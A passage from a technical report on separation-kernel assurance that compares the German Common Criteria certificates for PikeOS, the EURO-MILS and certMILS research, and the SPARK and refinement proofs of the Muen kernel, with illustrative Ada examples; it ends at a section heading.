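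The parts of a certificate age at different rates, though both companies treated it as a single thing that either lasts or expires. The proof about INTEGRITY-178B remains valid as long as the code it describes stays the same. The penetration test ages much faster, because it measured resistance to techniques that NSA testers knew in 2008 and 2011. A later fix to the kernel can make the product safer while invalidating part of the proof. Periodic renewal, which SYSGO practises, deals with new attacks. In 2019, the countries that recognise one another's certificates limited their validity to five years. Renewal updates the evidence only as far as the evaluators repeat the work, and the depth of that work still depends on the level the vendor chose.

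## PikeOS and the European certificates, 2012 to 2026

SYSGO wrote its own security target for PikeOS, claimed no protection profile, and asked Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) to certify the kernel on that basis. BSI issued four certificates between December 2018 and September 2023, and the commercial laboratory atsec carried out all four evaluations. Two European research projects ran alongside this work. EURO-MILS, which began in October 2012, produced a mathematical model of a separation kernel, and certMILS later drafted a new protection profile, but the certificates claim neither.

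### A microkernel and its server

PikeOS is a real-time operating system for embedded devices, built on a microkernel that manages memory, processor time and threads. This design keeps the code that runs with full hardware privileges to a minimum and leaves other services to less privileged programs. The PikeOS System Software, which runs without those privileges, sets up the partitions and the communication ports between them, then acts as a server for the programs inside the partitions. BSI (2022) compares it to a partition that holds every permission PikeOS can grant, so a flaw in it could be nearly as serious as a flaw in the microkernel.

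An engineer, whom BSI calls the integrator, writes the configuration vector when building the product. The vector assigns each partition its memory, devices, files, ports, initial programs and fixed windows of time on each processor core. A partition can hold a single small program or an adapted operating system. In the encryption device from the earlier sections, the network partition could run a complete guest operating system while the encryption partition ran a few hundred lines of code.

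The integrator can also give a partition "abilities", which are permissions to make particular privileged system calls. A program can pass its abilities on to programs it starts, or restrict them, but it cannot have an ability that its partition lacks. PikeOS guarantees separation only between normal partitions, which have two basic abilities and no others. A program in any other partition is in effect a trusted subject.

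The 2022 certificate for version 5.1.3 covers the microkernel, the code that adapts it to each processor family, and the System Software. It excludes the hardware, the firmware, the boot loader, any device drivers that run inside the kernel, and the platform support package, which adapts PikeOS to a particular board.

The omitted board code runs with the same privileges as the microkernel, so a fault in it could expose the secret partition's memory to the network partition. The certified parts can't run on a real machine without it. Leaving it out allowed BSI to cover three processor families with one certificate, whereas the first INTEGRITY-178B certificate covered one card. The routine that saves and restores registers is specific to a processor family, so it is presumably among the certified parts.

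### Four certificates in five years

| Issued | PikeOS version | Level | Processors | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2018 | 4.2.2 | EAL3+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv7, ARMv8 | 9 December 2023 |
| 7 March 2022 | 4.2.4 | EAL3+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv7, ARMv8 | 6 March 2027 |
| 20 September 2022 | 5.1.3 | EAL5+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv8, PowerPC | 19 September 2027 |
| 18 September 2023 | 5.1.3 for NXP processors | EAL5+ | NXP LS1023A and LS1043A | 17 September 2028 |

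The first certificate was at EAL3, with only flaw remediation added. EAL3 doesn't require the developer to provide source code, but SYSGO gave atsec the full source anyway, according to BSI (2018). The second certificate was a renewal, and its evaluation reused parts of the earlier one. BSI issued it 21 months before the first certificate was due to expire (BSI, 2022).

The 2023 certificate covered more software than the 2022 one. BSI (2023) lists the same checksums for the microkernel and the System Software as the 2022 report, so atsec evaluated the same core. The target now also included the board support code for two closely related NXP chips, a clock manager, and a driver that adds hardware support for guest operating systems, all of which run with the kernel's privileges. A network driver was part of the target too, but it runs in a normal partition, and the kernel's security does not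 depend on it.

The extension took about a year even though the core was unchanged. The laboratory reviewed the evidence for the new parts, revisited SYSGO's development sites and added another, and redid the tests and the vulnerability analysis. Green Hills had needed about as long for the Joint Strike Fighter board.

SYSGO sells the evidence to customers as a certification kit. According to SYSGO's *Common Criteria* page, the standard kit, like the 2022 certificate, covers the kernel but not board support. In a statement carried by the trade news site Evertiq, SYSGO said customers can reuse the material for approvals in aviation, cars, railways and defence.

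### What the plus sign added to EAL5

Both EAL5+ certificates have the same five additions. The Common Criteria define them as follows:

- ADV_IMP.2 requires a mapping between the design and the entire source code. EAL5 alone requires this only for a sample, which might not include the register-saving routine.
- ALC_CMC.5 requires advanced configuration management. Automated tools must log every change and show which other items it affects, and developers may not approve their own work for inclusion in the product.
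- ALC_DVS.2 concerns security at the places where the developer works. EAL5 requires measures to protect the product there, and this component adds a justification that they are sufficient.
- ALC_FLR.3 requires the same flaw-handling procedure as the US profile.
- AVA_VAN.5 requires the laboratory to search methodically for vulnerabilities and show that the product resists attackers with high attack potential. EAL5 alone requires resistance only to moderate attack potential.

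Except for flaw remediation, the requirements SYSGO added come from EAL6, including its standard of attack resistance. A full EAL6 evaluation would mainly add a formal model of the security policy, along with a more detailed design, a simpler internal structure, and stricter rules on coding and testing.

SYSGO overstates its AVA_VAN.5 result, describing it as "proving that only attackers beyond “High” potential could breach it in practice". BSI reported only that none of atsec's attack scenarios succeeded under the assumed conditions. SYSGO also lists secure boot among the functions that withstand such attackers. Secure boot normally relies on cryptographic signatures, but the evaluated product contains no cryptography, and BSI assumes that the boot loader works.

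### How atsec tested the kernel

The most detailed figures are from 2018. SYSGO had about 648 tests, of which atsec reran 55. The laboratory then wrote seven functional tests and six penetration tests. In one penetration test, it sent the System Software malformed messages, first varying their size and then putting invalid content into messages that would pass the initial checks. This crashed the sending partition but affected nothing else. BSI counted that as a pass, which is reasonable because a separation kernel need not protect a partition from itself.

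The evaluation of version 5.1.3 was more thorough, though BSI gives no totals. SYSGO's tests exercised nearly all functions, statements and conditions in the code. Up to 2.2 percent of the tests failed, depending on the processor and test suite. The evaluators concluded that none of the failures affected the evaluated functions, but outsiders can't check that judgement because the public report doesn't identify the failures.

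Between June and September 2021, atsec reran all the main test suites on a PowerPC board. For its own tests, it chose the configuration vector, a sensible target because an error there could undo the separation before any program runs. SYSGO's tools normally reject a faulty vector before it reaches the kernel, so the evaluators switched those checks off and gave PikeOS vectors with invalid memory references and other errors. PikeOS handled them as expected.

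BSI describes two of the penetration tests. One repeated the malformed messages, and the other bypassed SYSGO's programming library and made system calls directly, to test whether the kernel checked the call numbers properly. The evaluators ran their attacks on PowerPC, then gave the test code to SYSGO, which ran it on all three processor families and returned the logs. BSI considered all but one of the tests independent of the processor. That is a fair argument for tests of the kernel's logic, but it would not hold for attacks on timing or caches, which vary greatly between processors. BSI mentions no test of that kind.

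For the 2023 certificate, atsec ran the penetration tests in its own laboratory on the four-core NXP chip and wrote new tests for the driver that supports guest operating systems. It treated the two-core chip as equivalent and did not test it.

### Assumptions and conditions of use

An integrator who relies on the 2022 certificate takes on a good deal of responsibility. BSI lists five assumptions:

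- The integrator has approved all privileged software outside the evaluated part, including the board support code, and takes responsibility for its compliance with the security policy.
- The hardware, firmware and boot loader work correctly, with "no undocumented security critical side effect" on PikeOS.
- PikeOS has exclusive control of all the resources that it and its applications need.
- The site protects the machine physically, as the US profile also assumed.
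- The people who configure, install and operate the system are trustworthy and qualified, and follow the manuals.

The hardware assumption requires a memory-management unit that restricts what ordinary programs can reach. If such programs can use a device with direct memory access, the integrator must either switch that access off or control it with an I/O memory-management unit, a circuit that checks the addresses a device uses. The hardware must also offer a way to turn off or control any processor operating mode that PikeOS does not control.

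According to a note on the hardware assumption, PikeOS cannot guarantee the complete absence of side channels and covert channels because the hardware is imperfect. The integrator has to use all the available security features and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither the 2018 report nor the 2023 report includes this note. The 2023 report does not explain its absence, and nothing in that evaluation suggests that the NXP chips are free of such channels.

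This is more candid than the US profile's requirement but less useful to the integrator, because BSI's report gives neither a maximum capacity nor a way to calculate one. The integrator of the encryption device would have to work out how fast a hostile program in the secret partition could signal to the network partition.

Under the certificate's conditions, its holder must also tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability, whoever finds it, and users should install certified updates where they exist. If only an uncertified patch is available, users should ask SYSGO to have it certified and decide for themselves whether to install it in the meantime. BSI limits validity to five years because attack methods improve, and it recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, if another evaluation builds on the result. On its *Security Certification* page, SYSGO promises quarterly security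 bulletins, which help users decide whether to install a patch but do not replace a new evaluation.

### The EURO-MILS model

*Formal Specification of a Generic Separation Kernel*, by Freek Verbeek, Julien Schmaltz and colleagues, states that the EURO-MILS consortium wanted a more ambitious certificate for PikeOS, at least EAL5+, with the plus standing for formal methods that would satisfy EAL7. The document was due in September 2013 and is now available in an edition dated March 2025. It contains a model and its proofs, written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Verbeek and Schmaltz worked at the Open University of the Netherlands, and SYSGO employees were among the contributors.

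The team could not directly apply Rushby's 1992 theory, which treats a system as a simple machine with states, inputs and outputs. A real kernel call can take several steps, and an interrupt may arrive between them. For example, to send a message in the model, the kernel checks whether the policy permits it, waits until the receiver is ready, and then transfers the data. The processor may switch to another partition after any of these stages.

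Verbeek and colleagues built up the model in four layers:

1. The Kernel layer describes states, atomic actions, interrupts and switches between partitions.
2. The Separation Kernel layer adds a policy on which partition may influence which.
3. The Interruptible Separation Kernel layer splits each kernel call into a sequence of actions, and considers only sequences that could occur on a real system.
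4. The Controlled Interruptible Separation Kernel layer, CISK for short, lets the kernel delay a call or abort it and return an error.

Each layer reuses the proofs of the one before, so adding interrupts does not mean starting again.

The main theorem is that any kernel that fits the CISK model and satisfies a list of conditions on individual steps provides intransitive noninterference. Two of the conditions do most of the work. Let s ~u t mean that partition u perceives no difference between states s and t, and let step(s, a) be the state after action a. Leaving out some technical preconditions, they are:

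```
1.  if current(s) may not influence u
    then  s ~u step(s, a)

2.  if current(s) = current(t) = c,  s ~u t  and  s ~c t
    then  step(s, a) ~u step(t, a)
```

If u is the network partition, the first condition means that nothing the secret partition does during its turn changes what the network partition perceives. The second condition applies when, for example, the encryption partition is running. What the network partition perceives after the step may then depend only on what those two partitions could perceive before it. The secret partition's private files therefore cannot affect the result unless the encryption partition has already received them through a permitted channel.

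Proving these conditions for a kernel with CISK's kind of control was not enough to satisfy Rushby's exact definition. Verbeek and colleagues argue that his definition cannot be proved for their model and has to be rephrased. They also explain why they could not copy the work on seL4, another microkernel with extensive proofs. The seL4 team designed its kernel for verification from the start and kept interrupts mostly disabled, whereas PikeOS was an established product that had to handle them.

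To show that the theory could be applied, the team built a small separation kernel with message and event services and proved that it met all the conditions. They also showed how to derive its flow policy from configuration data that lists which program may access which object. The example is still far from PikeOS. Its interrupt function is a placeholder that fires once, at time step 42, and the function for setting error codes has no effect. The team calls the example simplistic and leaves a realistic model of PikeOS to later work.

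The model also treats every atomic action as taking one time unit, so the proof, like the one for INTEGRITY-178B, does not address timing channels.

EURO-MILS published a guide to its results in July 2016, but no BSI certificate appears to rely on the formal work. A certificate that covered a formal policy model would list the component ADV_SPM.1, and none of the four PikeOS certificates does. BSI's reports on the two EAL5+ evaluations mention neither Isabelle nor EURO-MILS. The research may well have improved SYSGO's understanding of its product, but a buyer who has heard of a PikeOS proof should not assume that an evaluator compared it with the code.

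### certMILS and the profile that nobody claimed

Europe produced several proposed successors to the US profile. EURO-MILS's *MILS Protection Profile* (2016) covered only the operating system. *MILS Complete Separation Platform Protection Profile*, by Furgel and Saftig of the German IT company T-Systems, also covered the underlying hardware. The EU-funded certMILS project then tried a modular design, with a short base profile for what every separation kernel needs and optional modules for the rest.

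Rico, Kurth and Hohenegger drafted the base profile in *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile*. certMILS's *PP Modules* explains that a module may add requirements to the base profile or refine existing ones. The project published three alternative modules for dividing processor time and planned others for I/O memory-management units, secure boot, secure updates and audit records. The SKPP had put nearly everything into one demanding package, but under this modular scheme a vendor of a simple kernel could claim the base profile and one timing module without paying to evaluate features that its product lacks.

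In April 2018, SYSGO led a workshop in Trondheim, Norway, to start an international technical community for the profile. Kernel vendors, laboratories, certification authorities and chip designers attended. In the survey by Schulz and colleagues that autumn, respondents generally agreed that separation kernels needed a profile and found the draft clear, but they raised substantial objections.

Hardware was the biggest difficulty. The draft excluded it from the target of evaluation, which one respondent considered a hurdle for many certification bodies. If the profile states only what the hardware must do, testers have to consider every processor that might meet the description. In addition, the memory-management unit, rather than the kernel, blocks forbidden accesses, so an evaluator could argue that a product without that unit does not enforce its own policy. The project was meant to make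 it easier to combine separately evaluated parts, but the same respondent described combining them as "a big hairy problem you have not addressed".

The draft also did not mention covert channels. Schulz and colleagues expected the subject to come up in evaluations at higher levels and asked where to discuss it. One respondent wanted the base profile to cover channels that need no cooperating sender, and a module or some other place to cover channels between two cooperating programs. Others objected to trusted partitions, which could violate the security policy. One felt that including them in the target contradicted the idea of a separation kernel.

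Respondents also disagreed on the depth of evaluation. Those who named a level wanted anything from EAL3 to EAL7. One wanted no level and preferred to limit the evaluation largely to vulnerability analysis, arguing that companies with excellent procedures can still deliver bad code.

The European Commission's research database, CORDIS, lists the modular profile among the project's results. *Compositional architectures and certifications in certMILS* describes trial subway, smart grid and railway systems that reused a certified commercial product. But no certified version of the profile appears to exist. When BSI certified PikeOS 5.1.3 in 2022, it recorded the product's conformance to protection profiles as "None", even though SYSGO had promoted the draft and atsec employees had helped write it.

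### Renewal under the EU scheme

No PikeOS certificate issued after September 2023 is known, and SYSGO still presents version 5.1.3 as its certified product. The 2022 certificates expire in March and September 2027. By then, SYSGO will probably have to seek certification under EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria-based scheme, which the European Commission established by regulation in January 2024.

A competitor, Kernkonzept of Dresden, has already moved its L4Re Secure Separation Kernel to the EUCC scheme. The kernel's certificate, BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026), is dated 16 April 2026 and is valid for five years. atsec again did the evaluation. Kernkonzept's *Re-Certification* announcement describes the certificate as one of the first that BSI issued under the scheme.

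The main practical effect of EUCC is on recognition. Under the older European agreement, other countries accept operating-system certificates only up to EAL4, so the work beyond EAL4 in PikeOS's EAL5+ evaluation is not formally recognised outside Germany. The worldwide arrangement covers certificates only up to EAL2 plus flaw remediation. Kernkonzept says an EUCC certificate is valid throughout the European Union without separate national procedures. Under EUCC, a national authority also continues to supervise the certificate, its holder and its issuer.

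EUCC does not make the technical examination deeper. L4Re was still evaluated under version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, at EAL4 with flaw remediation added. BSI nevertheless awarded it the EUCC assurance level "High" with AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to enhanced-basic attack potential. PikeOS has certificates with AVA_VAN.5, two levels higher, but without the "High" label. Buyers who compare the two kernels by that label will wrongly rank L4Re above PikeOS.

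### The American and German routes compared

| | SKPP, as applied to INTEGRITY-178B | German certificates for PikeOS 5.1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Formal policy model and interface specification; machine-checked proof about the hardware-independent part of the kernel | No formal model; semiformal design with a complete mapping to the source code |
| Hardware | One card and processor inside the target, examined at their interfaces | Processor, firmware and boot loader assumed to work; board support code included only in 2023 |
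| Covert channels | Developer's analysis and maximum capacity required, with NSA checks; Green Hills gave no fixed figure | No capacity stated; in 2022, BSI left the remaining risk to the integrator |
| Who attacks the product | NSA testers | atsec, a commercial laboratory; in 2022, SYSGO ran atsec's attacks on x86 and ARM |
| How long the certificate lasts | First certificate expired in July 2012, with no renewal after the profile's withdrawal | Five years, renewable |

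Both regimes concluded that the kernel resisted attackers with high attack potential, but they relied on very different evidence. The German certificate of 2022 covers far more machines than the American ones but provides correspondingly less evidence about each. BSI's 2023 certificate narrows that gap by including the board code, which took another year's work for two chips.

The German scheme handles certificate maintenance better. It requires the vendor to report vulnerabilities, sets an expiry date and lets the laboratory reuse old results, and SYSGO has already renewed one certificate this way. A company designing a new device in December 2026 can buy a version of PikeOS with a current certificate, whereas nobody has maintained the certificates for INTEGRITY-178B.

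## Muen and what its proofs establish, 2013 to 2026

Muen's developers and a group of outside researchers have proved properties of its code, but no certificate for the kernel itself is known. PikeOS, by contrast, has certificates that do not depend on any formal proof.

Reto Buerki and Adrian-Ken Rueegsegger wrote the first version of Muen for their master's thesis at the University of Applied Sciences Rapperswil in Switzerland. *Muen* (Buerki and Rueegsegger, 2013) describes a design for a kernel small enough to verify, with public source code so that outsiders could review it. *[ANN] Muen* (Rueegsegger, 2013) announced the public release in December 2013. Their company, codelabs, still develops the kernel with the German security company secunet.

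### Virtual machines on a fixed schedule

Muen runs mainly on Intel processors and uses VT-x, the hardware support that Intel added for virtual machines. VT-x gives the processor two modes. Rueegsegger and Buerki (2024), in *Muen Separation Kernel*, describe a design in which the kernel is the only software in the privileged mode. Every partition is a virtual machine in the other mode, whether it holds a complete Linux system or one small program. (Muen's developers call a partition and the program in it a "subject".)

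While a partition runs, the processor translates every memory address through that partition's page tables. Intel's VT-d, the I/O memory-management unit, restricts devices' memory access in the same way.

As in INTEGRITY-178B, the schedule is a repeating cycle of fixed time slots. A hardware timer ends each slot, and the kernel then switches to the next partition's registers and page tables. On a multicore machine, each core has its own sequence, and all cores wait for one another before a new cycle begins. Each partition stays on the same core. An engineer can prepare several schedules for different workloads, but nobody can write a new one while the machine is running.

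The kernel has no memory allocator, file system or device drivers, and it offers programs few services. A program can trigger a numbered event, such as a signal to another partition, but the kernel ignores any number that the configuration does not define. Messages pass through regions of shared memory called channels, and the sender can trigger an event to notify the receiver.

A guest such as Linux may also try to use hardware that isn't there. If it tries to access a missing serial port, the processor interrupts it and the kernel passes control to a separate monitor partition. The monitor, which can read and change the guest's saved registers, imitates the serial port and then lets the guest continue. This keeps complicated emulation code out of the kernel, though the guest has to trust its monitor.

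### The policy and the tools that compile it

Muen's developers call the configuration vector the policy. The engineer writes it as an XML file. Before the machine starts, Muen's tools check this file and compile it into page tables, device tables and constants for the kernel's source code.

At run time the kernel only applies the results. It has no record of which memory a partition can reach, and its address space does not include the partitions' page tables. This keeps the kernel small, but it moves the most important security decisions into the tools.

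Muen's tools are much larger than its kernel. AdaCore's *Muen Separation Kernel Written in SPARK* (2013) puts the original kernel at under 3,000 lines of SPARK, the language described below, and 300 lines of assembly. For version 0.7, a later research team counted about 3,000 lines in the kernel and 41,000 in the tools. An error in the page-table generator could break the separation as thoroughly as an error in the kernel, so a buyer who looks only at the kernel overlooks most of the critical code.

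Buerki (2021), in *[ANN] Muen version 1.0 released*, introduced Tau0, a trusted program that assembles the system image and replaces five of the earlier tools. Tau0 receives a list of commands, such as one to add a page of memory to a partition, and carries out each command only if the result would still obey a set of rules that must always hold. Mistakes in the other tools then don't produce a bad image, provided that Tau0's rules cover them. The developers eventually want Tau0 to reconfigure a running machine too, but Muen's website still describes Tau0's current mode as static.

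A user of Muen therefore has to trust:

- the policy, because the tools cannot know that an engineer granted a channel by mistake;
- Tau0 and any other tool whose errors Tau0 would not catch;
- the kernel, including its assembly code;
- the compiler and the proof tools;
- the firmware and boot software;
- the processor, including VT-x and VT-d;
- any program that handles sensitive data on another's behalf, such as the encryption program or a guest's monitor.

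### SPARK and its levels of proof

SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse. The version Buerki and Rueegsegger used in 2013 had no pointers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Programmers can add contracts to a procedure, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards.

The tool GNATprove examines the code without running it. For each operation that could fail, it generates a proof obligation, a logical statement that, if true, means the failure cannot happen. It then passes the obligation to automatic theorem provers. If they prove it, the result holds for every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

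SPARK users distinguish five levels of assurance:

| Level | What it establishes | Muen's kernel, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows the rules of SPARK | Yes |
| Bronze | Every variable has a value before use, and data flows as declared | Yes, with six checks justified by hand |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | Yes, with one check justified by hand |
| Gold | Selected important properties | In part: 69 checks of functional contracts |
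| Platinum | The code does everything in a complete specification | No |

Absence of run-time errors means the program never makes an error such as an out-of-range array access, an overflow or a division by zero. Many attacks begin with such an error. AdaCore reported that writing the kernel and proving this property took only eight person-months.

Rueegsegger and Buerki list 765 checks for version 1.1. Flow analysis settled 467 of them and the provers settled 291. The developers accepted the other seven on their own justifications, so the claim that the kernel has no run-time errors depends to a small extent on human judgement.

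For properties that the automatic provers cannot prove, the developers use Isabelle, the proof assistant that the EURO-MILS researchers used for their model. They can write an abstract specification in Isabelle and link it to the SPARK code. Their chapter on verification explains the method but reports no Isabelle results, and the project's website still describes the verification of kernel properties as ongoing.

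In September 2019, a reader of Muen's mailing list asked for academic papers or third-party reports supporting the claim about run-time errors. The reply, signed Adrian, pointed to the developers' own thesis. However, the source code and proof tools are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis instead of relying on the thesis.

### An array access that the tool can prove safe

The following simplified code looks up an event number supplied by a program in a partition. It is an illustration, not Muen's own code.

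```
type Action is (Ignore, Signal_Encryption, Yield, Sleep);

Table : constant array (0 .. 2) of Action :=
  (Signal_Encryption, Yield, Sleep);

function Look_Up (Number : Natural) return Action is
begin
   if Number <= 2 then
      return Table (Number);
   else
      return Ignore;
   end if;
end Look_Up;
```

The table has entries 0, 1 and 2. `Natural` is Ada's type for whole numbers from zero upward, so a hostile program could send 3 or 3,000. At the expression `Table (Number)`, GNATprove generates an obligation that amounts to this:

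```
known:     Number ≥ 0         (from the type Natural)
           Number ≤ 2         (from the if statement)
to prove:  0 ≤ Number ≤ 2
```

The provers discharge the proof obligation immediately. If the programmer had forgotten the `if`, only the first fact would be available, and the proof would fail because `Number` could be 3. Without the proof, the faulty version might pass every test that used a valid number. An attacker who sent 3 could then make the kernel either read beyond the table or raise an exception, depending on how the developers compiled it, and an exception in Muen's kernel halts the whole machine.

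### Error-free code that breaks separation

The second example calculates where a partition's memory is. Each partition has 256 pages, numbered 0 to 255, and the machine has 768 physical pages, called frames.

```
type Partition_ID is (Secret, Encryption, Network);
subtype Page  is Natural range 0 .. 255;
subtype Frame is Natural range 0 .. 767;

Start : constant array (Partition_ID) of Frame :=
  (Secret => 0, Encryption => 256, Network => 0);

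function Physical (P : Partition_ID; N : Page) return Frame is
  (Start (P) + N);
```

`P` can only be one of the three names, so the array access is safe. The largest possible sum is 256 + 255 = 511, which is a valid frame. GNATprove therefore finds no possible run-time error.

The network partition should start at frame 512, but somebody typed 0. Its page 7 is therefore frame 7, which is also page 7 of the secret partition. The network program can read every secret on the machine, even though the code causes no overflow or invalid access.

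To catch the mistake, somebody has to state the missing property, for all partitions P and Q and all pages N and M:

```
if  P ≠ Q   then   Physical (P, N) ≠ Physical (Q, M)
```

The property is false with the wrong table, for instance for page 7 of the secret and network partitions, but true if 0 is replaced with 512. This would be a gold-level proof, which the tool does not attempt unless someone requests it.

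In Muen, the policy tools generate the corresponding table, so it is not in the kernel. Every proof about run-time errors in the kernel would remain valid even if those tools made this mistake.

### A proof that Muen keeps partitions apart

In 2020, Haque, D'Souza and colleagues published a proof of separation itself in *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel*. They worked at the Indian Institute of Science and an Indian defence research laboratory, and Muen's developers helped them understand the kernel.

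Muen was difficult to verify mainly because each policy produces a different system. Proving the 41,000 lines of tools correct would have been very hard, and verifying each generated system separately would have meant starting again for every policy. The proof instead relies on the kernel being a template. Its code stays nearly the same across policies, and the tools only fill in values such as the number of partitions, the schedule and the page tables.

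They called their method conditional parametric refinement. A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract one can do everything the concrete one can. Their abstract system gives each partition its own computer, with its own processor and memory. Separate memory holds the declared channels, and a supervisor switches the computers on and off according to the schedule. This is essentially Rushby's set of separate boxes, written as an Ada program.

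Let B[u] be the abstract program for a policy, where u stands for the values taken from that policy, and let Q[v] be a model of the system that Muen generates, with v for the values that the tools fill in. The proof has two steps:

```
Step 1, once:               if R(u, v) holds, then Q[v] refines B[u]
Step 2, for each policy:    check that R(u, v) holds
```

R is a list of conditions on the generated values. The main ones are:

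- two different addresses, in the same partition or in different ones, never lead to the same physical memory unless the policy declares a channel there;
- the read, write and execute permissions in the page tables match the policy;
- the page tables contain no entries for addresses that the policy does not grant;
- the initial contents of memory, the schedule and the other kernel data match the policy.

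The first condition is the property missing from the second code example.

For step 1, Haque and colleagues defined when a state of the model corresponds to a state of the separate computers. Let mem(a) be the contents of address a on the secret partition's own computer, and table(a) the physical location that its page table gives for a. The two states correspond only if, for every valid address a:

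```
mem(a)  =  physical_memory(table(a))
```

The same must hold for every other partition. A partition's registers must also match, using the processor's registers if the partition is running and the saved copies if it is not. The researchers proved that the two systems correspond after start-up and that each operation preserves this correspondence, so it holds however long the machine runs.

Suppose the secret program writes to its page 7. On the separate computers, only the secret partition's memory changes, while in the model, one location in physical memory changes. If the network partition's page table also mapped a page to that location, the network partition's memory would change in the model but not on its separate computer, and the correspondence would fail. The first condition in R rules out this shared mapping.

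That condition also made the proof manageable. A complete page table is far too large for the provers to reason about entry by entry, but the proof only has to show that no two addresses lead to the same place by accident, not where each one leads.

### Size, effort and the link to older requirements

The abstract program has 793 lines and the model of Muen has 1,914. To compare them, the researchers combined the two into one program. It grew to 13,970 lines of code and 6,214 lines of annotations, partly because they repeated code to split the proof into cases. The kernel's handling of a clock tick alone needed eight cases. GNATprove's provers then checked the combined program.

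The longer version of *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020) gives the verification effort as three to four person-years. That is about five times as long as Buerki and Rueegsegger needed to write the original kernel and prove it free of run-time errors.

The longer version also connects the result to properties that security standards require, including some from the US profile. For example, a program cannot change another partition's memory except through a declared channel, and a partition's registers and memory do not change while it waits its turn. The forgotten register in the earlier examples would violate the second property. The paper derives these properties from the main theorem by written argument, so only the refinement is machine-checked.

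### Sixteen configurations

For step 2, the team wrote a tool that checks R for a given policy. Testing every address would take days, because a partition's address space has about 2^48 bytes, but a partition uses only around 1.5 gigabytes of that, in large contiguous blocks. The tool checks whether any two blocks overlap in physical memory, confirms that the page tables match the layout, and looks for entries that no valid address needs. These checks took 5.6 seconds on average on an ordinary computer.

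The team ran the tool on 16 configurations. Nine were demonstrations supplied with Muen, and the researchers wrote the other seven to resemble a system with several secrecy levels. The paper's introduction mentions proofs of correctness for 16 configurations, but the results include three failures, so at most 13 passed.

All three failures came from demonstrations for Muen 0.9, whose tools created shared memory that the policy had not declared. The researchers describe these cases as seeded faults, though nobody had planted them. They don't report that a program could exploit the sharing, and the developers may have intended it. But engineers review the policy, which omitted some of the routes between partitions.

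The team found no major problems in the kernel. They later updated the tool for version 0.9 and gave it to Muen's developers, who were interested in including it in their distribution.

To save space, Muen lets partitions share memory that none of them can write. The tool accepts this even without a declared channel, but the condition in the proof, taken literally, forbids it. The theorem as written therefore does not strictly cover such a system, though the difference looks harmless because partitions can't send each other data through memory that none of them can change.

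### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns a hand-written model of Muen, which includes the kernel's Ada code and imitations of the processor's registers, page tables and VT-x instructions. Haque and colleagues believe the model behaves like the real system, but they did not prove it. Rockwell Collins's proof for INTEGRITY-178B had a similar gap between its model and the C code.

When a partition stops running, the processor first enters an assembly routine, which SPARK cannot analyse. If that routine failed to save a register, the proof would miss the fault unless the researchers had reproduced it in their model.

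The model also simplifies the handling of forbidden actions by having the whole machine halt when a program attempts one. The real kernel looks up a response in the policy and may pass control to a monitor partition, which guest systems such as Linux rely on. The proof therefore establishes little about this handling, one of the more intricate parts of a practical Muen system.

The proof also leaves out concurrency. It treats operations as if they happened one at a time, although several of the tested configurations used four cores, each running its own copy of the kernel. The proof could therefore miss an error that occurs only when two cores access the same data at the same moment. The researchers left this problem to later work.

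Some of the remaining assumptions are mild. For instance, the processor's 64-bit clock counter must not overflow, which would take years, and the clocks on all cores must agree when scheduling begins. The proof also assumes, more broadly, that the hardware behaves as modelled. The model has no caches, so the proof does not address leaks through the timing of shared hardware.

The team verified Muen 0.7. Version 1.0 replaced the tool that generates page tables, and version 1.1 changed the scheduler. Running the checking tool on a new image can show that its page tables are sound, but the proof about the kernel would also need an update. No published update is known.

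The proofs of seL4 reach further than Muen's, because they establish full functional correctness and information-flow security and extend down to the binary code.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

The latest known release is version 1.1, from April 2024. Rueegsegger (2024), in *[ANN] Muen version 1.1 released*, describes several changes that affect security.

Groups of partitions can now share a time slot and take turns within it. This makes large systems easier to schedule, but partitions that share a slot can affect when the others run. Strict separation in time still requires giving each partition its own slots.

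The kernel can also install Intel's processor updates at start-up, some of which repair security flaws. An engineer can let a partition read the processor's temperature and energy use, but Rueegsegger warns that policy writers must consider this carefully because the readings expose a lot of information. The kernel proof and the page-table check would both pass whether or not the engineer allowed this access.

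Muen's developers have tested it on Intel machines up to the Alder Lake generation, and the project's website has instructions for building it for some 64-bit ARM boards. A small program running on Muen serves the website.

### Products that contain Muen

secunet uses Muen in the SINA Communicator H, a desktop device for classified calls and data. A user can switch between security domains on one screen, so keeping those domains apart is central to the product. According to secunet's *SINA Communicator H Factsheet EN*, it is approved up to GEHEIM, the German equivalent of SECRET.

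In announcing version 1.0, Buerki called this a certification by BSI. secunet's *SINA Communicator H Factsheet DE 2404* uses the German term "Zulassung", which means approval. According to a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, products that process classified government information need this approval from BSI. The approval procedure is separate from Common Criteria certification.

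The approval is still significant because BSI is unlikely to have approved the device for SECRET information without considering how it separates the domains. But the approval covers a complete product, including its hardware, so another company cannot cite it as a certificate for the kernel. The German factsheet lists some hardware versions as still awaiting approval, and Buerki does not describe what BSI examined in Muen.

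The second known product is NetHSM, a hardware security module from the German company Nitrokey. It stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Its main program runs in one Muen partition, and two Linux systems in other partitions handle the network and storage. Nitrokey states in its FAQ that NetHSM has no Common Criteria certificate yet but that the company is aiming for one.

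Nitrokey commissioned an outside review from Secfault Security. Three consultants spent two weeks on it in December 2020, mainly reading source code. Münch, Kopf and Breiden (2021), in *NetHSM Security Assessment Report*, praise the choice of Muen and list nine findings. These concern the application, not the kernel. One was a way to use a decryption key for signing.

This is weak evidence about Muen, however. The consultants concentrated on the application and excluded attacks on hardware. They also tested a version running in Docker, a system for packaging Linux programs, instead of the real device. Programs in Docker share the host's Linux kernel, so the tests probably did not exercise Muen's separation. Münch and colleagues describe Muen as "formally verified", which is accurate for run-time errors but could lead readers to assume that someone had proved the product's separation.

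### What a certificate would require

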